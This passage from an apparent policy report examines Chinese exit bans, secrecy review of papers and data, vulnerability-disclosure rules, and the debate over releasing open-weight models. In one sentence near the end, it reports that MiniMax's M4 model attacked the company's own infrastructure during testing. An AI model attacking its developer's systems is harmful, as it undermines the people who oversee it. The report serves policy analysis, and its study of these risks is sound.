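Zhou (2026), writing for the law firm DLA Piper in *China's new exit and entry regulation*, points out that this is the only one of the three grounds without a fixed time limit. A ban might last a month or several years, and the regulation's article on this ground does not require officials to review it after any set period. Oddly, someone who has endangered national security abroad can count on travelling again after three years, but someone who has mishandled an export licence has no set date.

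The clause's list of rules and its list of bodies that may decide are also open-ended, since both end with a Chinese word meaning "and so on". Paragraph 1 applies only after a person has served a penalty, but the technology clause doesn't require a conviction, a fine or any other prior finding. A ministry that wants to keep an engineer in China can apparently decide for itself that the engineer broke the rules.

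Article 6 requires the body that imposes a ban to tell the immigration authorities promptly and to inform the person in writing of the facts, reasons, legal basis and remedies. The body may withhold the written notice if it could affect national security, a criminal investigation or something similar. The article doesn't name the remedies or require a court to approve the ban.

Song and Guan, two more Han Kun lawyers, treat Article 6 as an added protection. For some people it will be one, since a person with written reasons at least knows what to contest. But they also write that the notice must come before the ban, which Article 6 does not require. The exception may also matter more in technology cases, where an engineer might first hear of a ban at the airport. A ministry that has imposed a ban to protect technological security can easily argue that explaining it would reveal what it is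 protecting.

### A violation or a valuable person

Song and Guan write that the technology clause applies only to a citizen who has committed a relevant violation, and that nobody may be kept in China "solely by reason of his or her occupation or employer". They add that the order creates no new system of exit approvals.

CISTEC, a Japanese centre that advises companies on security trade controls, reads it more broadly. In *出入国管理に関する国務院の規定* (2026), the centre links Article 4 to the reported Manus ban and argues that the order gives China a clear legal basis for stopping people who might threaten national security, even if they have broken no specific export rule. The Chinese wording supports Song and Guan's reading, because the clause begins with the violation. News reports often left the violation out. For example, AFP's story *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*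 (2026), carried by The New Indian Express, described exit bans on people "deemed to endanger" industrial or technological security.

But CISTEC may be right in practice, for a different reason. The order did not repeal the fifth item of Article 12, which has allowed bans without a violation since 2013. A ministry that cannot show a breach of export rules can use that older power instead, so the technology clause does little to protect a researcher who has done nothing wrong.

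Neither Article 4 nor Song and Guan's reading of it explains the reported travel approvals at private AI firms. Those approvals reportedly depend on a person's importance to the country, and an engineer can be important without having broken any rule. If the reports are accurate, the approvals rest on the older security power, pressure through employers, or unpublished instructions.

As for the approvals reported for spouses and children, Song and Guan write that Order No. 841 does not automatically extend restrictions to relatives. Their reading fits the text of Article 4, although they were discussing the families of public officials who apply for foreign nationality or residence.

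Song and Guan also distinguish employers' travel restrictions from exit bans, which press reports often conflate. An employer that keeps a passport or requires approval for private travel is applying an internal procedure, and a breach is generally a matter between the employee and the organisation. An exit ban exists only when a competent authority has formally imposed it and notified the immigration authorities. A ministry can impose a ban even if the employer has approved the trip, and travelling without the employer's approval does not in itself place an employee under a ban. Song and Guan are writing about public officials and others in sensitive posts, whose employers have established rules on holding passports, but the distinction also helps in interpreting the reports about DeepSeek.

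An exit ban stops travellers at the border even if they have a valid passport, while custody stops only those whose employer has kept their passport. Custody also comes with fewer safeguards, because Article 6 provides for written reasons and some remedy, with exceptions, for people under a formal ban but not for employees whose company holds their passport.

The law may eventually lead companies to impose something like the reported approvals without any further instruction from the state. Chen, Duan and Xie advise companies to review staff trips in advance as part of their export-control procedures. Song and Guan recommend controls before departure, with written records and clear limits on what travellers may discuss. They single out research staff in AI, integrated circuits and several other fields, even though they say that a job alone cannot justify a ban. The advice is sensible for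 a company facing a vague rule with serious consequences, but an engineer might then need a compliance officer's signature before every conference, which could feel much like needing government approval.

### Reassurance, criticism and use since September

The order alarmed many people who have nothing to do with advanced technology. ChinaTechNews' *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026), a reprinted Globe and Mail report, quotes Miles Zheng, a Beijing resident who felt no panic "until my social media was full of posts warning about Sept. 15". A week before the order took effect, the Cyberspace Administration of China tried to calm such fears online. It said the rules were aimed at those who break the law across borders and would not affect ordinary people whose trips are lawful, according to an Associated Press story, ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national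 security* (2026).

For most travellers that assurance is believable. A family going to Thailand has no controlled technology to transfer, and nothing in Article 4 concerns it. The assurance is less reassuring to an AI researcher, who may have a legitimate reason to travel and still not know which parts of a conversation would count as an export. It also came from the internet regulator, which Article 4 does not name among the bodies that decide on bans, although the article's open-ended wording might include the regulator.

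Human Rights in China (HRIC), an advocacy group, objects mainly to the second paragraph of Article 4, on conduct abroad. HRIC (2026) points out that the process includes no court, charge, defence or verdict, and fears that officials could treat attending a rally, giving an interview or donating to an organisation as endangering national security. It adds that people would learn of the ban only after they had come home. The text allows this, but officials could also give notice earlier. The procedural complaint applies equally to the technology clause, which also leaves the decision to officials. The fear about rallies and interviews applies less directly, because the technology clause at least requires a breach of a trade or technology rule, or of something similar.

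Business advisers expect the order to slow commerce. CMS's *China strengthens counter-sanctions and export control regime* predicts that Chinese companies will become more cautious about exporting technology and that foreign partners will face longer negotiations and more paperwork. The consultancy Trivium, quoted by the Associated Press, saw the rules as further evidence that China is serious about keeping key technology and know-how at home.

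Since 15 September, public reporting has not named anyone banned under the technology clause. The order may be too new, or officials may prefer older, quieter methods that don't require a written reason. Bans may also exist but have stayed secret. The order does not require officials to publish their decisions, and a person who has received no notice and has not tried to travel would have nothing to report.

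## State review of Chinese papers, research data and conference participation

A researcher who cannot leave China can still send a method abroad in a paper, a dataset or a conference talk. Most Chinese rules on these channels are older than the travel approvals and cover all of science. They leave much of the checking to the researcher's employer, so outsiders rarely see it. Central authorities took charge on two subjects, the origin of COVID-19 and undisclosed software flaws, and both cases left enough evidence to study.

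### How an employer checks a paper

Under Article 2 of the State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, information is a state secret only if it affects national security and interests and someone has classified it through a legal procedure, so a sensitive subject alone does not make a paper secret. The Provisions on Science and Technology Secrecy, issued in 2015 by the Ministry of Science and Technology and the state secrecy bureau, set out the details for research. Article 9 requires classification if disclosure could, among other things, weaken national defence or reduce the international competitiveness of Chinese technology. A better way to train language models could plausibly meet the second test. But Article 11 forbids officials to classify anything already public in China or abroad, or anything whose spread they could not effectively control.

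Under Article 15, a person or organisation that produces a result that may need classification must first protect it and then obtain a decision. Ministries, provincial bodies and the organisations they authorise can classify results themselves. Other organisations, presumably including most private AI companies, apply to their superior body. Those without one apply to the ministry responsible for their field or, if there is none, to the provincial science department.

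Article 29 requires staff whose work involves state secrets to complete a secrecy review before they publish a paper, apply for a patent or take part in an academic exchange. American officials with security clearances have a similar duty. If the project is classified, Article 34 makes the organisation running it responsible for the review. An author whose paper fails the review cannot publish it, but Article 38 forbids employers to hold this against the author when they award prizes or promotions.

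These articles do not oblige every Chinese scientist to submit every manuscript for review. Article 28 is broader and requires organisations that handle such secrets to check their foreign exchanges and public releases. Some journals also ask for proof of a check. The *Journal of Radars* offers a template on which the employer's secrecy office certifies that the text, data, algorithms and publicity material contain no secrets. Authors cannot submit to *Systems Engineering and Electronics* without a stamped review form or an undertaking signed by every author. Both journals cover subjects with obvious military uses. International AI conferences don't ask for Chinese secrecy certificates, so any check on papers sent to them depends on the employer.

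Reviewers may also miss secrets. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), who edit a journal at China's Air Force Engineering University, warn that AI can extract secrets efficiently from published work and that combining information from different sources makes leaks more likely. They propose that journals use screening software, with editors in charge of the process.

Many of the approvals Chinese scientists need before submitting a paper have nothing to do with secrets. On a 2026 form from Beijing Institute of Technology, authors vouch for their honesty, and a supervisor approves the paper's quality and the payment of its fees. The science ministry's October 2024 model rules on research integrity include a review before publication to catch misconduct. The need for a signature is therefore weak evidence of state control.

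Universities can restrict more than the law requires. Northwest A&F University has an "internal matters" category for information that is not a state secret but that it considers unsuitable to release for some time. The University of Chinese Academy of Sciences is more open with theses, which are public unless they come from a classified project or contain state secrets.

The State Secrets Law now has a similar category. Article 64 requires government bodies and related organisations to protect "work secrets", meaning unclassified information from their official functions that could do harm if it leaked. Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?* argues that the concept applies mainly to government staff, but concedes that it created a more ambiguous area. A computer scientist who advises a ministry on AI policy may well hold work secrets, but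 an engineer at DeepSeek who writes up a training method probably does not, unless the method draws on something the government supplied.

### Research data

The State Council's *Measures for the Management of Scientific Data* (2018) apply mainly to data from publicly funded research, which Article 19 makes open by default. Under Article 20, each institution decides what to classify, for how long, and who may use the rest. Article 25 bars open sharing of data that involve state secrets, national security, the public interest, trade secrets or personal privacy. Under Article 26, if someone abroad needs secret data for a joint project, the institution must get approval from the government department above it and sign a confidentiality agreement with the user. Article 27 requires institutions to set up a security and secrecy review for any data they provide to outsiders.

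Article 14 affects ordinary scientists most. When a foreign journal asks for the publicly funded data behind a paper, the authors must give the data to their own institution before the paper is published. Article 14 does not require the institution to approve the paper, but the institution then has a copy of the data and some time to object, which may lead cautious authors to ask permission first.

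These measures mostly do not apply to a private company's training data. Article 15 requires privately funded data to be submitted only if they involve state secrets, national security and the public interest, and encourages companies to submit the rest. Those categories are vague, though, and a company that wants good relations with officials may not insist on a narrow reading.

Sending data abroad can also require a security assessment by the Cyberspace Administration. Its March 2024 provisions on cross-border data flows narrowed this requirement considerably. Under Article 7, an ordinary company or university needs an assessment to export "important data", personal information about more than a million people in a year, or sensitive personal information about more than 10,000. Article 3 exempts data from academic cooperation that contain neither important data nor personal information,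 and Article 2 lets holders assume that their data are not "important" unless the authorities have said otherwise, either directly or in a published notice. A university can therefore send a benchmark of mathematics problems abroad without an assessment, but it needs one to send identifiable scans from 20,000 hospital patients.

### Papers on the origin of COVID-19

Early in the pandemic, the Chinese government set up central review of publications on an entire subject, COVID-19, within weeks. On 24 February 2020, a laboratory at the Chinese Center for Disease Control and Prevention introduced new approval procedures for publications, citing "important instructions" from Xi Jinping. In early March, the State Council put all publication on COVID-19 under a special task force. The Associated Press obtained the order and reported that it applied to universities, companies, and medical and research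 institutions, and called for publication to proceed like "a game of chess" with guidance from propaganda teams.

Universities received separate instructions in a document dated 10 March and stamped by the education ministry. They had to get approval from the ministry and the State Council's task force before announcing results on the virus's origin, transmission, treatments or vaccines. A researcher gave the document to the journal Nature. *China is tightening its grip on coronavirus research* (Silver and Cyranoski, 2020) also describes a second notice, dated 7 April, which required central approval for papers on the origin of the virus, including preprints and blog posts. Other COVID-19 papers needed only the approval of a university's academic committee, which had to consider their "academic value and timing".

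CNN's *Beijing tightens grip over coronavirus research* describes the review process for a paper on the coronavirus's origin. The university's academic committee reviewed the paper and sent it to the education ministry's science and technology department, which forwarded it to the State Council's task force. The authors could submit it to a journal only after the university had heard back.

A school at Fudan University in Shanghai posted the April notice online, apparently by mistake, and then removed it, but archived copies survived. When CNN called the number at the end of the notice, a ministry employee confirmed it. *China censors research on coronavirus origins* (Jung, 2020) describes a cached version of a similar notice from the China University of Geosciences in Wuhan, which named the science ministry as the approving body. The State Council's early March order stayed secret until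 December 2020, when *China clamps down in hidden hunt for coronavirus origins* (Kang, Cheng and McNeil, 2020) reported on dozens of pages of leaked government documents.

Some Chinese scientists welcomed the review as quality control. A widely reported paper in January had suggested on weak evidence that snakes were the virus's host, and Alice Hughes, a conservation biologist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, told Nature that vetting would stop similar papers. Poor papers were a real problem, but a team that manages public opinion is poorly suited to judging virology. Radio Free Asia's *China Issues Strict Curbs on Coronavirus Research* reported that the April notice followed a meeting of the task force's public opinion management team.

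The orders reached scientists unevenly. Hughes had a paper approved by her academy and then by the science ministry within 72 hours. But in mid-April, Chen Jin-Ping, who was studying the virus's origin in Guangzhou, and a research dean in Suzhou had heard nothing about ministry approval, although the rule covered them. Some vetting was older than the notices. The editorial director of a Chinese epidemiology journal told CNN that papers on "major topics" had always needed approval from three levels of organisations.

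The effect on what China published is harder to establish. Very little about the search for the origin had become public by the end of 2020, which Kang and colleagues blame on the controls. Gregory Gray, a Duke University epidemiologist who oversees a laboratory in China, told them he did not know whether his Chinese colleagues' data were inconclusive or had been suppressed. The Chinese virologist Zhang Yongzhen offered a simpler explanation: "We've been looking, but we haven't found it." We can't tell which explanation is right without knowing how many papers the task force received and refused, and nobody has published those figures. The review of papers was also only one of several controls. In 2024, the Associated Press' *Toxic* reported that the authorities had closed laboratories and barred researchers from leaving the country.

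### Software flaws and the 48-hour rule

The second case is easier to follow because the legal text is published. In July 2021 the Cyberspace Administration, the Ministry of Public Security and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued rules on security vulnerabilities, which are software flaws that an attacker can exploit. Since 1 September 2021, Article 7 has required companies to report flaws in their products to MIIT within two days. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes the duty as current.

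Article 9 limits what researchers may disclose. They may not publish a flaw before the maker has released a fix, unless the maker agrees and they report to the authorities. They may not release code that demonstrates an attack or exaggerate how serious a flaw is. They may not give details of an undisclosed flaw to anyone abroad except the product's maker. Schneier noted in *China Taking Control of Zero-Day Exploits* (2021) that this exception still lets Chinese researchers warn foreign companies.

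Many security researchers elsewhere also wait for a fix before they publish, but the Chinese rule is unusual because it gives the government early knowledge of the flaw. In *Sleight of hand*, a report for the Atlantic Council, Cary and Del Rosso (2023) found that after a researcher tells the company about a flaw, the company tells MIIT, which shares the information with the police ministry and the national computer emergency centre. That centre's partners include an office of the Ministry of State Security, whose intelligence officers could use an unfixed flaw to break into foreign systems.

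The text places the duty to report on product makers, but regulators have applied it more widely. In December 2021 they suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud, a leading private technology company, because it had told others first about a serious flaw in Log4j and failed to report it to the state. Log4j is a free software component that Alibaba did not make.

Public disclosure in China fell after the rule took effect. The emergency centre's database of flaws in industrial control systems, which run equipment such as power plants and factories, gained a few hundred entries a year from 2018 to 2020 but only ten in 2022. The centre also published fewer flaws overall. Cary and Del Rosso argue that if MIIT were passing the reports on to the makers, the flaws would have appeared in the database once the makers fixed them. One foreign company told them it had seen far fewer reports from China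 about its products.

These figures fit the claim that the rule keeps flaws secret, but they don't prove it. The database's operators may be waiting for fixes, as Cary and Del Rosso also suggest, and companies may have lost interest in a voluntary database once they had to report to a compulsory one. An earlier Atlantic Council study found that American trade restrictions on particular Chinese firms had already reduced those firms' reports to foreign companies. The evidence about how the state uses the flaws is even weaker. In 2022 Microsoft observed that hacking groups based in China were using more previously unknown flaws, and called this a "likely" result of the rule. The Strategist's *How China is using network vulnerabilities to boost its cyber capabilities* (2022) accepted that explanation, but Microsoft had less than a year of data.

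China restricted security experts' travel before it restricted the disclosure of software flaws. In 2017 the Ministry of Public Security stopped Chinese experts from going to foreign hacking competitions, which paid hundreds of thousands of dollars for new flaws and passed them to the makers to fix. This cut off the main route by which flaws left the country. One Beijing company then said it would give priority to a database run by the Ministry of State Security, and in 2021 the authorities required companies to hand over flaws. If officials now think of AI methods as they thought of software flaws, the travel approvals might also be an early step, though nothing published shows such a plan.

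The rule already applies to AI companies when their models find software flaws. A Chinese laboratory may report a flaw in foreign software to the software's maker, but Article 9 forbids it to share unpublished details with foreign AI safety researchers.

### The NeurIPS dispute and conference attendance

In March 2026 a dispute over American sanctions reduced Chinese participation in NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences. On 23 March the organisers published a handbook that linked to a US government sanctions database and indicated that the entities in it could not take part. The database listed dozens of Chinese entities, including the AI companies Megvii and CloudWalk, according to The Wire China's *The AI Science Separation* (2026).

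The China Association for Science and Technology (CAST), the country's largest federation of scientific societies, responded within days. Its *Statement* (2026) of 27 March confirms that CAST stopped taking applications to fund attendance at NeurIPS 2026. It also stopped counting papers accepted there as representative achievements in applications for its own projects. The Star's *China tech groups call for boycott of top AI conference* (2026) reports that the China Computer Federation and the Chinese Association of Automation urged their members not to submit papers or do academic work for the conference. Some senior researchers resigned over the rule, according to Caixin Global's *Top AI Conference Tightens Sanctions Compliance, Snaring Chinese Tech Giants* (2026).

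The organisers then backed down in part. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, reports that the original link covered more restrictions than NeurIPS had to follow. The organisers replaced it with a narrower list of sanctioned people and companies, and said their policy was the same as in earlier years.

CAST's measures affect funding and career credit but don't forbid anything. A young academic who depends on CAST grants has a good reason to submit a paper elsewhere, while an Alibaba researcher whose employer pays for the trip loses little. The association also said it would still recognise the academic influence of NeurIPS papers that Chinese scientific societies had evaluated fairly. The measures don't involve checking manuscripts for secrets, and researchers could submit the same papers to other international conferences.

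Published accounts of the dispute give no count of Chinese papers lost to the boycott. Even an accurate count would be hard to interpret, because the loss of funding, the sanctions rule, the travel approvals and any secret review of papers could all reduce the number of Chinese papers. Separating these effects would require comparing NeurIPS with conferences that had no such dispute, and private companies with universities.

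Institutions also routinely control conference attendance. At the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, a student making an official trip to a conference abroad needs signatures from a supervisor and the head of the research unit, and must submit the invitation and a copy of the paper. The conference has normally accepted the paper by then, so this is a poor way to keep a method secret. Tsinghua University's departments need approval before offering to host an international conference in China, and the university's international office passes their applications to a higher authority. This gives officials some control over which foreign researchers meet Chinese researchers in China.

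### Whether the state reviews AI papers

Claims that the Chinese state systematically reviews AI papers before publication rest on inference rather than documents. The secrecy provisions clearly apply to classified AI projects and the people who work on them, and some universities and journals also check other work. But no published rule requires private AI companies to send their papers to a government office, and no leaked notice like the one at Fudan has shown such a requirement.

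Some evidence supports this inference. The government has reviewed papers centrally before, has made private companies report software flaws, and reportedly now decides which AI researchers may travel. It also has a practical reason to act before publication, because once a method is published, the state loses most of its legal means of keeping it in China. Under Article 11 of the secrecy provisions, officials cannot classify what is already public, and the Commerce Ministry's proposed export catalogue would exclude technology that researchers have disclosed in papers.

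Leading Chinese companies have kept publishing. DeepSeek's paper on its R1 model appeared in Nature in September 2025, six months after the first reports that the company's staff had lost control of their passports. The government may have reviewed and approved the paper, since it had little to gain from blocking it when anyone could already download the model's parameters. Nor can readers tell from a published paper what a company left out. A laboratory that omits its best training method may be following an official instruction or, as American laboratories also do, protecting itself from competitors.

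The COVID-19 case gives a rough idea of how likely an order on AI papers is to leak. The education ministry's April notice went to many universities and was public within days, while the State Council's order took about nine months to come out. An order to every university that does AI research would therefore probably have leaked by now, but telephone instructions to the heads of five companies might not have.

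## China's debate over releasing its strongest models openly

Chinese laboratories publish the parameters of some of their best models for anyone to download. These open-weight releases give outsiders the finished model, which is more than they would get from a research paper explaining how to build one. Beijing has let the releases continue, though a government determined to keep all AI know-how at home would presumably stop them before restricting conference talks. Chinese officials have, however, discussed limits with companies and drafted export rules that would cover the most capable models.

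### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI, one of the start-ups that officials had reportedly told to reject American capital, launched its model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, an analysis by Cheung and Wang (2026) for the Jamestown Foundation in Washington, reports that K3 beat every rival in blind tests of frontend coding (building the visible part of websites and apps). Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI who now works at OpenAI, wrote the day after the launch that it was surprising that Beijing still let companies publish the parameters of such a capable model. Moonshot uploaded K3's parameters on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule.

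Officials therefore had eleven days between the launch and the upload to intervene. They also had reason to pay attention, since Reuters had reported nine days before the launch that the government was considering limits on such models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, infers from K3 and two earlier releases, DeepSeek V4 and Z.ai's GLM-5.2, that Beijing did not see their open distribution as an unacceptable risk. That is probably right, but a government that has not settled its policy can also let a release go ahead by default. A ban would also have been awkward because Xi Jinping opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the day after the launch and called on countries to "encourage open source and openness".

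### The Commerce Ministry's talks

Reuters reported on 7 July that officials had spent the past month meeting technology companies about restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones (The Straits Times, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). The Ministry of Commerce led the meetings, and NDRC officials attended. The companies included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (a start-up also known as Zhipu). The talks came soon after the order to undo the Manus sale and the publication of Order No. 837 on outbound investment.

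All of this comes from three unnamed people. Two of them said the proposed limits covered both closed models and more open ones. Only one said that officials had considered using the national security law to punish people who leak or steal a company's AI technology. That person also said officials had brought up new restrictions on who may fund AI start-ups. The two government bodies and the three companies did not respond to Reuters.

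Two sources said the scope of the limits was still under discussion and that they might apply only to future models. Reuters could not establish whether or when the limits would take effect.

A security offence might affect individual researchers more than the limits on models would. Moonshot chose to publish K3, so the release was not a leak. But when an engineer takes an unreleased model or a training recipe to a new employer, the company can usually treat it as a trade secrets dispute. A national security offence would make it a matter for the state, even if nobody had classified the material as a state secret. The idea of such an offence is known only from a single anonymous source, and no published rule has yet adopted it.

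### A scholar's proposal for three tiers

In May 2026, the Intellectual Property Court of China's Supreme People's Court held a roundtable on regulating open-source AI. Chen Bing, a legal scholar at Nankai University, proposed dividing the technology into three tiers. Developers of basic, general-purpose technology would only have to file a notice with the regulator. Strategic and frontier technology would face export controls and a security assessment. Companies would in principle not open-source core technology that bears on national security, or would do so only under strict limits.

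This was one scholar's proposal. The court's journal gave it some prominence by publishing a summary of the discussion, but the court did not adopt it. Reuters mentioned it only as a hint of what the Commerce Ministry might do, and attributed it to the participants in general.

Cheung and Wang name several Chinese legal experts who, like Chen, favour regulation by tiers, including Zhou Hui, who led the drafting of a model AI law at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences. Another scholar, Huang Li, wants a list of models that nobody may release openly, such as those whose parameters could help someone make biological or chemical weapons. By late July, Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account run by the state broadcaster CCTV, was explaining the reasoning behind tiers to the public.

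Cheung and Wang conclude from this that a tiered system "appears to be gaining support". In their summary, they say that Beijing is "converging" on one, but their evidence doesn't show that, since they also describe the system as still under discussion among legal scholars and in official media. Webster thinks the government has not decided. In the speech that many observers took as an endorsement of open models, Xi also asked for AI to remain secure and controllable, and Webster sees an unresolved tension between the two aims.

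### Why Beijing tolerates open release

China is short of computing power. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that the country had only 5% as much as the United States, and that this put it two years behind. Cheung and Wang argue that open release partly makes up for the shortage, because developers around the world improve the models. Users who run a model on their own hardware also don't use the developer's chips, which a company like Moonshot needs to train its next model.

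Open models also help Chinese chipmakers, who can tune their products to run them. Liang said that four Huawei chips were needed to match one from Nvidia, so chipmakers have a lot to gain from better software. Government offices, banks and the armed forces can also run an open model offline on classified data, without relying on a foreign supplier that might cut them off.

But Moonshot could give K3's parameters to Huawei or a ministry under contract without publishing them. If chips and offline use were Beijing's only reasons for open release, it could restrict the best models to users in China and lose little.

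China would find it harder to gain influence abroad if it kept its models closed. Downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones in 2025. Developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, and Singapore's national AI programme built a recent model on it. In July, 29 countries founded the World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai, and Cheung and Wang see access to models as its main offer to developing countries. Zhang Huibin, a Chinese law professor, argues that countries which adopt the models will "naturally accept" the technical standards that come with them. This is unproven, since a developer in Nairobi can download Qwen without adopting any Chinese rule.

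The companies have their own reasons to release models openly. Li Zixuan, a product director at Z.ai, said in 2025 that the company had kept its flagship model closed until DeepSeek's R1 showed how famous an open release could make a developer. Li also said that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's paid online service unless its models were open.

Lab leaders at the Shanghai conference told Alvin Graylin, a fellow at the Asia Society, that they had felt no government pressure to close their models. They described Alibaba's decision to keep some models closed as a business matter. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) gives three possible explanations for the conflict with the Reuters report. The labs may not have been told, officials may disagree among themselves, or the planned restriction may be narrower than a general move to closed models.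 The first explanation can't apply to anyone who knew about the July meetings at Alibaba, ByteDance or Z.ai. Executives speaking to a foreign visitor at a state-backed conference may also have preferred not to mention pressure.

### Why it may stop

A senior engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that publishing a model's parameters changes little for China's security. Few people have enough computing power to use the largest models at a dangerous scale. The United States does, but it already has stronger models. The engineer's argument is reasonable for now, but it gets weaker as Chinese models catch up and as the cost of running them falls.

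The risk of cyberattacks is the most likely reason for China to change its policy. Two of Reuters' sources said Chinese authorities were deeply worried about Mythos, an Anthropic model that can find and exploit software flaws. Washington allowed only selected organisations to use it. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego says in Shen (2026), *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy*, that Beijing "may make the same calculation as the US" once open models carry similar risks. China's 48-hour reporting rule gives the government early knowledge of software flaws, but a downloadable model that finds them could let others discover them first.

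Webster agrees that cyber risk could lead China to stop releasing its strongest models openly, but thinks the risk was not yet great enough in August. By then, British and American government testers had found that leading Chinese models were well behind in offensive cyber abilities. Webster is more doubtful about the common prediction that the Communist Party will close the models to keep them from dissidents. The most capable models can need hardware worth millions of dollars, and anyone who used one to reach a large Chinese audience would still have to get past identity checks and surveillance.

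### The October draft

The draft export catalogue of 16 October, issued by the Commerce Ministry (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry, is the closest thing to an official answer so far because it covers large models. According to a post by Yuyuan Tantian, summarised in *DeepSeek and MiniMax cleared to take AI models abroad, state media says* (2026), the catalogue would cover a large model if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, if it had more than 2 trillion parameters, or if it ranked among the ten most capable in the world. The training threshold is 100 times the level at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training altogether.

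Covered models would still be easy to publish. The Commerce Ministry told reporters that open-source releases of AI technology would qualify for automatic licences, so a company could report a release and go ahead almost at once. Access through an app or an online service would not count as an export, but installing a restricted model abroad would. For such installations, the ministry mentioned automatic licences only in lower-risk cases, such as installation on the company's own overseas cloud. A laboratory might therefore need an ordinary licence to install a model on one foreign customer's servers, but only an automatic one to release the same model openly worldwide.

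According to Yuyuan Tantian, the rules would ban the export of models trained on China's "core data", so automatic licences presumably would not cover them. Even with automatic licensing, officials would learn of releases in advance and could later switch to real reviews.

The published draft is much milder than the July talks suggested. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told Yuyuan Tantian that the ministries had changed some controls after a first draft, and that the published version reflected many of the companies' concerns. The ministry describes its approach as management by tiers and categories, as Cheung and Wang had predicted, but it has not adopted Chen's strictest tier for powerful models in general. Public comments closed on 15 November, and no final catalogue appears to have followed by early December.

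Until there is one, the interim registration requirement remains in force. Yuyuan Tantian reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese AI company, had registered and "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights". Neither company immediately replied to Reuters about this. The ministries' notice describes only a duty to register and sets no test that a company could fail, although "licensing rights" sounds like permission. Companies must also name the recipient and the destination country, which makes little sense for a file that anyone can download. EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) also reported on 22 October that Z.ai, which had been in the July talks, had meanwhile made its GLM-5.3 model available for download.

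### Companies set their own limits

Some Chinese companies already keep their best models closed. ByteDance does not publish its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells Qwen 3 Max only as an online service, although it has released most of the Qwen family. Chinese media reported that Alibaba's engineers had wanted full release while its managers cared more about revenue.

DeepSeek gave a different reason for holding models back when it published a risk policy on 3 December. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) explains that DeepSeek will sort each unreleased model into one of three levels by comparing it with other companies' models. A new ethics committee of at least seven people must approve releasing the parameters of models in the upper two levels. The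 table compares the policy with Chen's proposal and the October draft.

| Scheme | Status | Lightest treatment | Middle treatment | Strictest treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen Bing's proposal | A scholar's suggestion, May 2026 | Basic technology: file a notice | Frontier technology: export controls and security assessment | Core security technology: no open release, or a very limited one |
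| Commerce Ministry draft | Open for comment until 15 November 2026 | Unlisted technology: free to export | Restricted technology: licence needed, automatic for open release | Prohibited technology: no export |
| DeepSeek's policy | Company policy, December 2026 | Weaker than the best open models: release after a safety assessment | At least equal to the best open models: extra risk analysis and committee approval | At least equal to the best closed models: release only with a sufficient safety margin |

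DeepSeek's levels depend on what its competitors do. If Moonshot publishes a stronger model, a DeepSeek model that once needed committee approval may no longer need it. This has some logic, because a second model of the same strength adds less danger than the first. But if every laboratory used the same rule, each release would make the next one easier to justify, and nobody would be responsible for the total danger.

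刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, reports that DeepSeek will test models intended for open release more strictly, without the safeguards it runs on its own servers, because people who download the models do not get those safeguards. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with profit. The committee's members come mainly from DeepSeek's own teams, and it can invite outside experts but does not have to.

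MiniMax has gone further by restricting an actual model, its new M4. *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters* (Ma, 2026), published by the state-run Global Times on 8 December, reports that MiniMax left some capabilities out of the public version and will offer them only to a few research institutions in China. MiniMax said that in testing the model had broken modern encryption schemes with no publicly known weaknesses and had attacked the company's own infrastructure. M4 has 2.7 trillion parameters, which puts it above the size threshold in the October draft, but the draft would not have required this restriction if MiniMax released the model openly. The restriction resembles the limited release in Chen's top tier, and MiniMax presents it as its own decision. The article also says that leading companies are delaying the release of parameters,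 but it gives no example of a delayed model.

### After the upload

Officials can impose an exit ban years after an engineer learned something and lift it later, but they can't undo a model's release. Once people have copied, altered and shared K3's parameters, neither Moonshot nor a regulator can find all the copies, so a later ban would affect only the company's next model.

Webster says the Chinese government "certainly has the ability" to stop companies from releasing parameters, by legal or other means, which is easy to believe given what officials did to the Manus sale. K3 is therefore only weak evidence against an enforcement advantage, because a government can have a power and decide not to use it. K3 isn't evidence for such an advantage either. Nobody has publicly identified a finished model that Chinese officials ordered a laboratory to withhold, so it is unclear how quickly such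 an order would reach a company like Moonshot or whether a copy would get out anyway. An order to withhold K3 would have had to reach the company and take effect within eleven days.

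## How the Communist Party and the state reach into private AI firms

Chinese officials have several ways to order a private company to withhold a model like Kimi K3. The Communist Party has organisations inside most large companies, state funds own shares in some of them, and regulators license their products and can summon their executives. But officials set up several of these channels for other purposes, such as policing online content, and a right to intervene in a company doesn't necessarily bring influence over what its researchers work on. This weakens the conclusion, common in foreign accounts, that the channels together give the party control of the firms.

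### Party organisations

Party organisations are Communist Party cells or committees inside a company, university or other body. A workplace needs at least three party members to form one. China's Company Law has covered them since 1994. It requires companies to provide the "necessary conditions" for the organisations' activities, and companies can count the cost as a management expense.

Party organisations have less formal power in private firms than in state-owned ones. In a state-owned company, the party organisation discusses major decisions before the board takes them, and the party secretary also chairs the board. Neither rule applies to private firms, where the employees who belong to the party elect the secretary. The party wants more influence over private firms. In a policy document translated by CSIS, a Washington think tank, its Central Committee calls on party officials to "guide"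 private companies in improving their governance.

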